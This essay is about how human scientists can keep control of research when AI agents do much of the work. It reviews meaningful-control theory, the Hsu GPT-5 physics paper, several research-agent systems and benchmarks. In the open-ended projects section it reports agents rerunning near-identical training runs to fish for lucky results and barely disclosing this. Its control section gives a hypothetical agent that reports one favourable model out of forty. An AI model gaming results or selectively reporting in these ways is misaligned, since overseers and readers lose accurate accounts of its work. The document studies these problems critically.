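# How human scientists can stay in control of research when AI does much of the work

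## What does it mean for scientists to be in control of research?

Scientists are giving AI systems more of their work, including proposing hypotheses, running analyses, proving theorems and drafting papers. An *AI research agent* is a system that carries out several of these steps by itself. People still sign the papers, and journals, universities and funders still hold them responsible. They are in control of the research to the extent that they directed the work and understand it well enough to have caught a mistake.

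A paper that *Physics Letters B* published in late 2025 is a useful test case. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, is its only author, but he credits the main idea to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, in his post about the work, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*. Hsu was testing several models on the physics in his own 2014 paper when GPT-5 suggested a new approach to the problem and produced the equations at the core of the new paper. GPT-5 and two other models, Gemini and Qwen-Max, then did calculations, looked for errors and generated the finished text. Hsu's protocol has one model propose a step and a second model check it. Even so, he warned that experts can miss an AI's mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

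The physics question is whether quantum mechanics could be slightly nonlinear without breaking relativity. In a nonlinear theory, the law for how a system changes would depend on the system's state. Under relativity, observers can slice spacetime into successive moments in different ways, and predictions must not depend on the slicing. GPT-5 suggested testing this by pushing the slice forward at one point and then at a distant one, repeating in the opposite order, and checking whether both orders give the same state. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, concludes that nonlinear theories generally fail this test.

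Within weeks Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the test measures the wrong property. It passes theories made of purely local terms and fails those that couple distant points, whether or not they are nonlinear. The real obstacle, which Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified 35 years ago, is that measuring one of two entangled particles would instantly change the law governing the other. GPT-5's criterion doesn't involve entanglement. A second physicist, Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, called the paper's central claim incorrect, because a correct calculation shows that local nonlinear theories pass. Both critics reject the paper's argument, but Oppenheim counts the instant influence as a violation of relativity, while Diósi holds that causality fails but the equation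 keeps its relativistic form. Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's longer blog post, superposer's *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), that physicists still propose nonlinear theories and that the question deserves a closer look with the tools of quantum field theory.

Hsu's control consisted of picking a topic he knew, judging GPT-5's suggestion worth pursuing, running the models and submitting the result. He wrote in the acknowledgements that he had checked every aspect of the paper and took full responsibility for it. He also wrote that he had used AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", but his post describes much more use than that. By the post's account, GPT-5 was an *AI co-author*, meaning an AI system whose contribution would earn a person authorship, whether or not the paper names it. Oppenheim credits Hsu with unusual openness about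 this, and without it nobody could discuss the case. Oppenheim also asked three leading models of the time to review the paper. None found the error without explicit prompting, which is a poor sign for any protocol that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

### The research cycle

To say which parts of a project a person controls, we need names for the parts. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a common source of these names, is a standard list of the roles people play in producing a paper, and many publishers have adopted it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) adapts and extends it into phases of research. The first phase, conceptualization, includes reading the literature, choosing a question and forming hypotheses. Methodology is the choice and design of a method. Investigation is carrying out the method, which can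 involve running experiments, collecting data or writing software. In validation, researchers check that their own results reproduce, and in interpretation they decide what the results mean. The next phases are writing and then community evaluation, in which other people referee the work, criticise it and try to replicate it. *Reproducibility* is whether others get the same result from the same data and methods, or from a new study. Supervision, the oversight and mentoring of the people doing the research, continues through every phase.

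The phases overlap and repeat, and humans and AI divide the work within each one. In Hsu's project, GPT-5 came up with the approach and Hsu decided to pursue it, both of which are part of conceptualization. The note "AI assisted with conceptualization" could describe that project or one in which a student asked a chatbot to summarise three papers.

Machines have worked on parts of this cycle since the 1960s. DENDRAL, developed at Stanford in the 1960s and 1970s, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra. BACON later searched numerical data for equations and rediscovered known laws. People supplied the data for both. In 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues let an AI system control laboratory equipment for the first time. Adam, a later robot scientist for yeast genetics, represented background knowledge and rival hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between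 the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls Adam the first machine to make new scientific discoveries on its own through such cycles, though King led the project. Adam's successor, Eve, screened drug candidates and became a model for self-driving laboratories, in which each round of results determines the next experiments. Language-model agents are a more recent addition, and some take a project from an idea through code to a finished manuscript.

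King sorts such systems into six levels of autonomy, and people do less as the levels rise. At level 0 people formulate the question, the hypotheses, the experiments and the conclusions. By level 3 they specify an objective, the available actions and the boundaries, and the system runs the experimental loop within those boundaries. At level 4 they set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review. These levels measure how much people intervene, but intervention does not always amount to control, since a person can intervene constantly in a process they do not understand.

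### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers first worked on this problem for weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that autonomous weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but designers and policy-makers had no detailed theory of what the phrase required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person in the loop may only press a button when a light goes on. Even a person who makes a real causal difference lacks meaningful control, in their view, if he or she cannot appreciate what the system can do. They adapt their two conditions for control from a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

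The first condition is *tracking*. A system under meaningful human control responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the relevant facts and to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If those facts or reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently in the right way. One example of a system that fails this condition is an image classifier that scored well at telling wolves from huskies by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

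The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and likely effects, and that same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Although everyone acts in good faith, nobody is in control because no one person meets both requirements.

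Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack fully controls the weapon, and is culpable for that reason.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) applies the two conditions to science. Tracking means that an instrument, method or project meets the standards its field accepts, and that scientists can establish that it does. Tracing means that at least one scientist can tell how an outcome came about. In a polymerase chain reaction, a routine technique for copying DNA, biologists can check each step against current benchmarks and explain how the final product arose. Ratti treats control as a matter of degree and as relative to a goal. A model that sorts tumours into types may be too complex to explain how cancer works, but doctors can still test its classifications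 against clinical and laboratory measures, so they have control for classification but not for explanation. Ratti's version of tracing drops the requirement that someone accept that others will hold them to account. The rest of this discussion keeps that requirement because it matters for research.

Suppose a group asks an agent to find out from hospital records whether a drug shortens recovery. Tracking requires that if the group has a reason to exclude children, the agent leaves them out of every stage of the analysis, and that if the drug had no effect, the agent would report none. An agent that tries forty statistical models and reports only the one that shows a benefit fails the second requirement, even if it obeyed every instruction. Tracing requires someone in the group who can explain how the agent got the main result from the records, knows where such agents tend to go wrong, and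 expects critics to come to them. A *run log* and a *decision record* help. The run log stores what the agent did, including code, tool calls and discarded attempts, so in this example it would show the other thirty-nine models. The decision record is a short note, kept during the work, of which research choices AI influenced and who approved them.

A gap like the one with weapons can arise in a research group that uses an AI agent. The data analyst knows the agent's weaknesses but sees the paper as the professor's. The professor will answer for the paper but thinks the agent is more reliable than it is.

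Hsu's paper only partly meets this test. It does fairly well on tracing, because he had published on the problem, knew that models make mistakes and put his name to the result. If Oppenheim is right, it failed on tracking, in the same way as in the husky example. The criterion's results for the theories in the paper looked reasonable because it responded to locality, a related property, instead of the one the paper was about.

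### Four things that scientists can lose

Losing control of research can mean losing any of four things, and each can go while the other three stay.

*Understanding* is the ability to explain a claim, challenge it, and do the work behind it without depending on any single AI system. A mathematician may choose a conjecture, have the training to work on it, and take responsibility for the paper, yet be unable to explain why the AI's proof works. The proof may still be correct. *Formal verification* uses a computer to check that each step of a proof follows, with the proof written in a language such as Lean. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish a *verified finding*, which has passed this or another check its field accepts, from an *understood finding*, which people in the field can also explain, defend and contest.

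*Direction* means deciding which questions are worth pursuing and what the findings mean. A laboratory that takes each new question from the top of an AI agent's ranked list has lost direction, even if it can defend every result it publishes.

Skill is harder to separate out. Heidari and Mohseni count it as part of understanding, but it disappears more slowly. A group can be able to explain this year's paper but unable to produce next year's unaided. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, worry that young chemists in self-driving laboratories may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong, although their senior colleagues still know.

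*Accountability* means that someone must answer for a piece of work and can face sanctions if it is wrong. A team may have chosen an analysis, understood it and been able to redo it, but still lack accountability if the professor blames the postdoc for an error and the postdoc blames the software company.

### Approval in name and in substance

A common way to keep people in charge is to have a person approve the work at the end. For example, a professor might receive a finished manuscript from an agent that
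chose the research question itself, so the professor had no say in the direction. The manuscript presents one analysis and omits the discarded ones, so the professor can follow the argument but can't challenge it. The professor also hasn't done this kind of analysis by hand in many years. The professor is still accountable, because their name is on the paper, but that does little to prevent errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that blaming someone who lacked the knowledge and opportunity to act otherwise may be unfair and hard to enforce.

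*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence or judgement, makes the position worse. A tired scientist reading a fluent manuscript is prone to it. Leonel da Silva and colleagues also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which described how automation leaves operators to watch for rare, serious failures while it erodes the skills they need to deal with them. Their recent example is the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 its team reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, two outside chemists, reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new, and *Nature* later published a correction. Human authors had approved the original paper, and the correction depended on other people who still had the skill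 to examine the evidence themselves.

Approval is nominal when the approver could not realistically have said no. For approval to be substantive, Heidari and Mohseni ask that a named person be accountable for each research question and conclusion, endorse it for reasons they can state, and have real authority to reject what the AI proposes. Colleagues can question the researcher in a talk, an examination or peer review to find out whether the answers hold up without the AI, though nobody can observe whether the researcher formed a view before or after reading the AI's.

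The approval need not come at the end, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control doesn't require a person to be close to the action when it happens. A group may control a project even if nobody approves its individual steps, provided the group chooses the question, decides in advance which results would count against its hypothesis, and knows its agent well enough to tell when the agent will follow those instructions.

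## How much of a research project can AI now do?

A group that wants to control an agent without approving every step has to know what the agent does and where people make decisions. Three well-documented systems automate different parts of the research cycle. The AI Scientist takes a topic and produces a machine-learning paper. Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses for people to test, and Kosmos analyses a dataset that a scientist supplies.

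### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with academic collaborators. The system works only on machine learning, where the experiments are computer programs. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases of the system's work.

A person first names a subfield. A language model fills an archive with ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments, and drops any that a literature search shows to be too close to published work. In the second phase, the system runs the experiments. One version modifies a working program that a person has supplied, while a second writes its own code and searches a tree of alternatives. This second version runs several variants in parallel, marks those that crash or produce misleading plots as buggy, and usually branches from the most promising of the rest. It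 starts with a basic prototype, then moves on to tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. A model picks which result to carry forward from each stage, but people wrote the stopping rules and set the computing budget. In the third phase, the system turns its notes into a paper, and in the fourth, an automated reviewer scores it. The version that writes its own code takes from several hours to more than fifteen hours to produce a paper.

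The team tested the system at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. People gave the system the workshop's theme, kept the most promising outputs at each stage, and picked three papers for their fit with the theme, working code and correct formatting. They did not change the text. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

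One success in three is the rate for papers that people had already selected, and the rate for everything the system writes could be much lower. Yamada and colleagues point out that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have written the same papers anyway, along with others. That is true of the successful paper, but the additional papers could have lowered the success rate.

They also report that the automated reviewer rated papers by newer models more highly. On papers from 2025, its decisions matched the conference's about as well as human committees' decisions match each other. But its mistakes leaned towards leniency. It accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the comparable figure for human reviewers was 17%. The improvement may be real, but the automated reviewer is too lenient to establish how good the papers are.

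### Co-Scientist

A scientist using Co-Scientist, which runs on Google's Gemini models, begins by writing a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints and a description of what a good answer would look like. The system turns this into a list of criteria and hands the work to specialised agents. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes what each agent does. The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. The Reflection agent reviews the drafts for errors and novelty. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, simulates a debate about each pair, and updates their Elo ratings, which are borrowed from chess and rise with each win. The Evolution agent revises the top-rated hypotheses, for example by combining ideas or simplifying one. Another agent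 groups near-duplicates, and a sixth passes recurring criticisms back to the rest.

The scientist can revise the goal, criticise a hypothesis or add one at any time. At the end, people choose which hypotheses to test, and they run the experiments.

In the main test, the team looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. All three already had some evidence to support them. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence of working against the disease, and gave the system no expert feedback while it worked. Experts picked three drugs from the new list, and one, KIRA6, had an effect. KIRA6 halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a control line without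 leukaemia. Two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so they were less sensitive to the drug than the control cells. The team also tested seven drug combinations the system proposed. Five were synergistic in one leukaemia line and three in another.

For liver fibrosis, experts selected three of the system's proposed targets, and drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in small lab-grown models of liver tissue. Microbiologists at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread among so many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not yet published it. Within two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer, that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses. The match is impressive, though the microbiologists had already found a question that was worth asking and had an answer.

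The results were less striking in a blind comparison, in which experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals the experts had written. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 2.5 is the average expected if the experts had no preference. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says the evidence supports a narrow claim, that the system generated candidates that then did well in laboratory tests, in settings guided by experts.

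### Kosmos

A scientist gives Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, a research objective and a dataset. Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, carried out by agents that either write and run analysis code or read papers. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which its makers call a world model, and uses this record to propose the next round of tasks. When it judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports in which each statement cites a piece of code or a paper. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues report in *Kosmos* (2025) that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. No person has to make any decisions during a run, but experts in each field checked the findings afterwards with their own analyses.

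Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries. Three reproduce earlier human results, and the team counts the other four as new, including a proposed mechanism of ageing in neurons. In one reproduction, Kosmos received data on the brain chemistry of mice that cooling had protected from brain injury. Like the original researchers, it concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to rule out a rival explanation, but couldn't because the data came from a single point in time.

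Seven academic groups estimated that a full run did work that would have taken them about six months. A second estimate, based on 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, was 4.1 months. More than half of that time is for reading 1,500 papers, which few people would do for one question. The estimates are therefore better measures of the volume of work than of the time saved. People also still have to find the errors, since independent scientists judged about a fifth of the statements in a sample of reports to be wrong.

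### Papers that passed peer review

Other companies have submitted AI-written papers for peer review. Autoscience, a start-up, announced in March 2025 that its system Carl had papers accepted at ICLR workshops, in a track for very short papers. The company says its staff told Carl at set points whether to continue or stop, and checked the citations and formatting. For the first paper, they also helped with the related-work section and polished the language.

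A paper by Intology's Zochi system appeared in a more selective venue, the main proceedings of the leading language technology conference ACL 2025. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees. Hsu's physics paper, which involved much more human steering, passed review at a journal.

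Acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that a company can submit many cheaply produced papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

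### Designing experiments

Tests that compare AI with experts on the same problem give better evidence of what AI can do. One is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures two parts of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but not the third, picking good problems. It consists of eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI models, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The 24 human experts, who had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the same coding agent and limits, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

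The score is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months since 2023.

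These problems all have a fast and reliable score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four of them, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by novelty and found no components new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this may reflect the short, well-defined tasks as much as any limit of the models.

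In mathematics, a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus.

### Open-ended projects

Two studies gave agents a whole project, and both found much weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first, in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. People had developed this method, and the agents' models had never seen it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved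 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the human paper but still did not match it. The standard is high, because the human attempt worked well enough to publish. Epoch AI has so far reported on only one such method.

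Kirgis and colleagues took away the numerical target as well. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions written by people, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was trained on. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

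The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the researchers the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Humans intervened only to fix the agent software, grant a 24-hour extension and ask for a more readable draft. The team found the agents' early hypotheses close to its own first ideas.

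The agents' judgement was much worse. They tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent with the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the project, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

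Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. But a second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Opus 4.8 also took part in TasteVal, where its multiplier was 0.84, close to the best expert's level. It nearly matched experts there, when it had a score to improve, but did poorly on the papers, when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

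Newer models have come out since, and results like these can go out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

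### Are agents built for discovery?

Some researchers think the gap comes from how agents are designed. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this argument about autonomous research in the natural sciences, where an attempt to make a new material can take months and the result still needs interpretation. They accept that agents are useful collaborators, and they exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can report an error within seconds.

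People usually choose the research problem before the agent starts. In research on solid-state batteries, a model can search for materials that conduct ions well, but people have to judge whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is limiting progress in the field. Agents can also choose a question, though there is little sign yet that they do it well. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent picked its own questions within a broad area and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at about workshop level and low in novelty.

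Bisht and colleagues also argue that models learn from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and practical laboratory knowledge. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures beat experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds. This suggests that laboratories could improve models by recording their failures and training models on them.

They also object that training models on people's preferences pushes the models towards consensus. In their own experiment, 12 models from four providers tended to converge on similar hypotheses. They add that most benchmarks test single predictions, whereas a scientist has to revise beliefs as physical results come in. TasteVal partly answers this objection because its models learn from one experiment to the next, but all the experiments are run on a computer.

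Yamada and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect larger and better models to fix many current failings, as has often happened in machine learning once a method begins to work, but they are unsure whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. OpenAI reports growing use of agents in its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company finds its coding agents working in six phases of research, including choosing directions, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that more computing power became available at the same time. The number of experiments also doesn't show whether the agents chose good directions.

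Both sides agree that agents can do a great deal once people have specified the problem, but they disagree about whether scale will enable agents to do the rest. TasteVal's trend supports the optimists on experiment design, but nobody has measured a comparable trend for choosing problems or recognising that an approach has failed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the team behind the two rejected papers plans to repeat its tests regularly, and the results could eventually provide one.

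### The division of labour by phase

The table below uses the phases of research from the previous section. Its second column lists work that agents have completed without help, whether or not they did it well. For AI research alone, Epoch AI has a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

| Phase | What AI does alone | What AI does with people | What people still do |
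|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and sometimes picks its own question | Develops a scientist's goal or first guess into ranked hypotheses (Co-Scientist) | Choose the field and the goal, and judge which questions matter |
| Methodology | Designs computer experiments, with expert-level efficiency when there is a clear score | Suggests laboratory tests that experts select and adapt | Decide what evidence would settle an open question |
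| Investigation | Writes, repairs and runs code; analyses data that it receives | Names drugs and targets that people then test | Collect the data and do most laboratory work |
| Validation | Repeats runs and reviews its own drafts | Links each claim to code or a paper for people to check (Kosmos) | Redo key analyses independently and look for lucky or selected results |
| Interpretation | Draws conclusions, sometimes far beyond the evidence | Proposes mechanisms that specialists assess | Decide what the findings mean and when to abandon an approach |
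| Writing | Produces complete papers with figures and citations | Drafts papers that people correct and polish (Carl, Zochi) | Make the argument clear and approve the final text |
| Community evaluation | Writes reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection | Goes through peer review with people helping to answer the referees (Zochi) | Make the final decisions, criticise published work and try to replicate it |
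| Supervision | Assigns tasks to other agents | Continues or stops on a signal from staff (Carl) | Set budgets and limits, train researchers and answer for the work |

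## Why should people understand and direct science if AI does it better?

People still choose most research problems and decide when to abandon an approach, largely because AI does these things badly. That reason would disappear if models improved enough, so Heidari and Mohseni look for reasons that would last. They assume that AI already does the main work of science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people do, but not that it shares human values.

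Heidari and Mohseni begin with an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture, and they think people should use both. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works or continue the research if the oracle stopped answering, and someone would still have to decide what to ask it.

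### The case for automating as much as possible

The same assumption also supports taking people out of research almost entirely. When a person reviews an AI's choice of hypothesis, method or conclusion, they either agree, which only adds delay, or disagree and are probably wrong. In medicine, people could die because of the delay. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) says that a "cognitive bottleneck" increasingly limits science, from processing information to generating and validating hypotheses.

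People may also be unable to understand the best ideas. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues write in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026) that larger models are starting to explore hypotheses too intricate or alien for human reasoning. A rule that scientists must understand an idea before they pursue it would exclude these hypotheses.

*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes how Mario Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, which hundreds of researchers have been improving for twenty to thirty years. The AI found more than a dozen designs that are more sensitive, at least in theory. After studying them for half a year, the physicists could calculate how the designs would perform but still could not see why they worked. The calculations don't depend on the AI, so an advocate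 of automation can reasonably ask why anyone needs to know more before building one of the detectors.

People could also come to understand a discovery after AI has made it. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain machine discoveries with diagrams, simplified models and exercises, and answer people's questions. They have seen no practical effort to build one. But if AI is going to outperform people at physics, it might also be better at teaching it.

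None of these authors wants to remove people altogether. Krenn and Champion expect humans to set the broad directions of science and allocate its resources. Zenil and colleagues want systems that work at machine speed but stay tied to human priorities and to forms of understanding suited to each field. The most defensible version of the case is therefore that people should choose the goals and AI should do nearly everything else.

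### Durable collective human understanding

Heidari and Mohseni answer that science has another indispensable aim besides reliable results, which they call durable collective human understanding. They define this as a community's "shared grasp of how and why the world works", which people show by explaining, predicting and contesting claims. It is collective because each member can grasp only a part, as long as the members together grasp the whole. It is durable only if they pass these abilities on to new researchers, since an archive of correct results can remain after everyone who could explain them is gone.

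This understanding has three parts. Comprehension is being able to explain a claim, critical assessment is being able to challenge it, and capability retention is keeping the skills to do the work without relying entirely on one AI system. Heidari and Mohseni think heavy use of AI mainly threatens the last two, because people can often still follow a result they could no longer challenge or reproduce.

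Understanding doesn't determine what is worth understanding, so it must also serve human ends and values. Public institutions and the communities that research affects should decide its goals, priorities and uses. Researchers should decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The two groups sometimes have to decide together, for example on how much evidence is enough when a mistake could have serious consequences.

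Even if AI produces correct results, one reason for people to stay involved in science is that understanding is worth having for its own sake, and nobody gets it just by being told the answer. Shah argues in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* that years of doing research also change how a person thinks, and that this change is part of the value of science. This is a good reason for people to want to be scientists, but a weaker reason for patients to wait longer for treatments that AI could find sooner.

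The second reason is practical. People who understand a system can anticipate, diagnose and correct its failures. An AI that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate in a new domain, or may not pursue human goals, and a check that relies entirely on the same AI can't settle either question. Understanding also lets people reuse a result. Krenn's group built an algorithm, Theseus, that draws its designs for quantum experiments as simplified graphs. When Theseus found a way to entangle qubits, which have two basic states, the physicists saw at once why it worked and extended it to systems with more states. With earlier designs, they usually needed weeks to understand the physics.

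The third reason is collective self-determination. A society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest or correct what they don't understand. Evans and Duede warn in *After science* (2025) that human control over nature is beginning to outpace human understanding of it, and that in some cases control seems possible with no understanding at all. In the past, curiosity led people to seek understanding, which often brought control as well. Evans and Duede fear that if control comes without understanding, people may lose some of the curiosity that leads them to new questions. Krenn and Champion likewise ask what would motivate scientists once they were being taught about the universe instead of exploring it.

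Heidari and Mohseni disclose how they used AI to develop this argument. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Anthropic's Claude then suggested the wording of the definition, which she adopted with minor changes, and identified four of the main objections. A review by ChatGPT led Mohseni to propose self-determination as part of the basis for human direction. By their own standard, this use of AI is acceptable as long as they can defend the argument without it.

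### Slower cures

If AI could cure a disease years sooner by working alone, more people would die if humans stayed in charge. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and they still use lithium without fully knowing how it works. An AI-found drug that passes clinical trials can go to patients while scientists study its mechanism. In the framework's terms, the drug would be a finding that is verified but not yet understood.

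This is a strong reply, and the slow pace of drug development makes it stronger. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that a newly proposed drug may need a decade of testing. Trials depend on human volunteers, and bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion by one estimate. Tomašev and colleagues expect the backlog to move to the laboratory and the clinic as generating ideas becomes almost effortless. Scientists could use those years of testing to work out how the drug acts, often without delaying it.

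The objection remains stronger where tests are quick, and it always applies to money. Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding the next one. They add that, in an extreme case, humanity's survival could depend on people who can rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. That is a reason to maintain a body of experts, but it doesn't show that every project should move at a pace people can follow.

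The framework also allows an exception for research so urgent that AI should handle both the investigation and the interpretation without waiting for humans to understand the work. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, must approve the exception democratically. Researchers must disclose it, and the results get priority for later study. Humans keep authority over the goals throughout. This seems workable for a pandemic. But cancer and heart disease kill millions of people every year, and the framework doesn't say whether deaths on that scale are exceptional. If they are, the exception covers much of medicine. If they aren't, some patients will be harmed because research was delayed until humans understood it.

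### Trust in people and in machines

Scientists already accept many results that they cannot check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this is rational. Someone who has good reason to think another person has evidence for a claim can reasonably believe the claim without seeing the evidence. Hardwig's main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps 50 more, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things "vicariously" or the community knows them and no individual does.

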